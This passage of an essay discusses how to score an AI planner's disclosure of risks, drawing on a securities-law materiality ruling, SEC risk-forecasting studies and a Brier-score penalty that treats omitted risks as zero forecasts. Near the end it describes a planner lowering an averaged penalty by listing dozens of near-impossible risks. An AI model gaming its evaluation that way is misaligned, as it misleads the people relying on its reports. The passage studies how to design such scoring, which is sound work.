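A developer could also limit which risks count. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that companies asking for shareholders' votes had to disclose a fact if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important to their vote. It rejected a broader test, partly because fear of liability might lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A similar test for plans would count the deletion but not a few seconds' delay. But the person or model applying it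 would have to identify which risks matter, and an evaluator able to do that would need less help from the planner.

Later outcomes can provide some of that knowledge. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) turned the risk sections of American companies' official filings into 6,109 questions with deadlines, such as whether a betting company would have to leave a state. A language model then used the company's later filings to answer each question. About a third of the events happened, though some, such as a new share repurchase, were not harms.

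The researchers then trained another model to predict the events, penalising it by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The average gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 14.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The model was less good at telling which risks would occur, since its Brier score of 0.198 was only 12% better than the score from giving every risk the same probability.

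Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities on average, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) found that training on five different rules produced forecasters with different strengths.

The filings experiment would not by itself discourage omissions, because its questions came from risks the companies had disclosed or implied, and the companies' own filings determined the answers. To discourage omissions in plans, someone other than the planner would have to record what went wrong, including harms the plan never mentioned.

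One possible score treats every unmentioned risk as a forecast of zero. Suppose a harm has probability *p* and severity *L*, and the penalty is L times the Brier score. Leaving out the risk costs L × p on average, while stating the correct probability costs L × p × (1 − p). Disclosure therefore saves

L × p².

Without a penalty for each listed item, every possible harm would be worth listing. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per item. Listing a 2% chance of an incomplete backup with a severity of 100 reduces the expected loss by 0.04, so the planner should include it. Listing a 5% chance of a brief slowdown with a severity of 1 reduces the expected loss by only 0.0025, so the planner should leave it out.

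The evaluation must add up the penalties rather than average them. Otherwise, a planner could lower its average penalty by listing dozens of near-impossible risks, each with almost no penalty, alongside one uncertain risk.

A useful warning can also be scored as wrong if the evaluator acts on it. If the evaluator reads about the deletion and copies the names first, nothing is lost and the warning looks like a false alarm. The developer could instead score the plan as written by running it on a copy of the database, where nobody acts on the warning. This is practical for a deleted column, but not for a plan that can't be tested safely.
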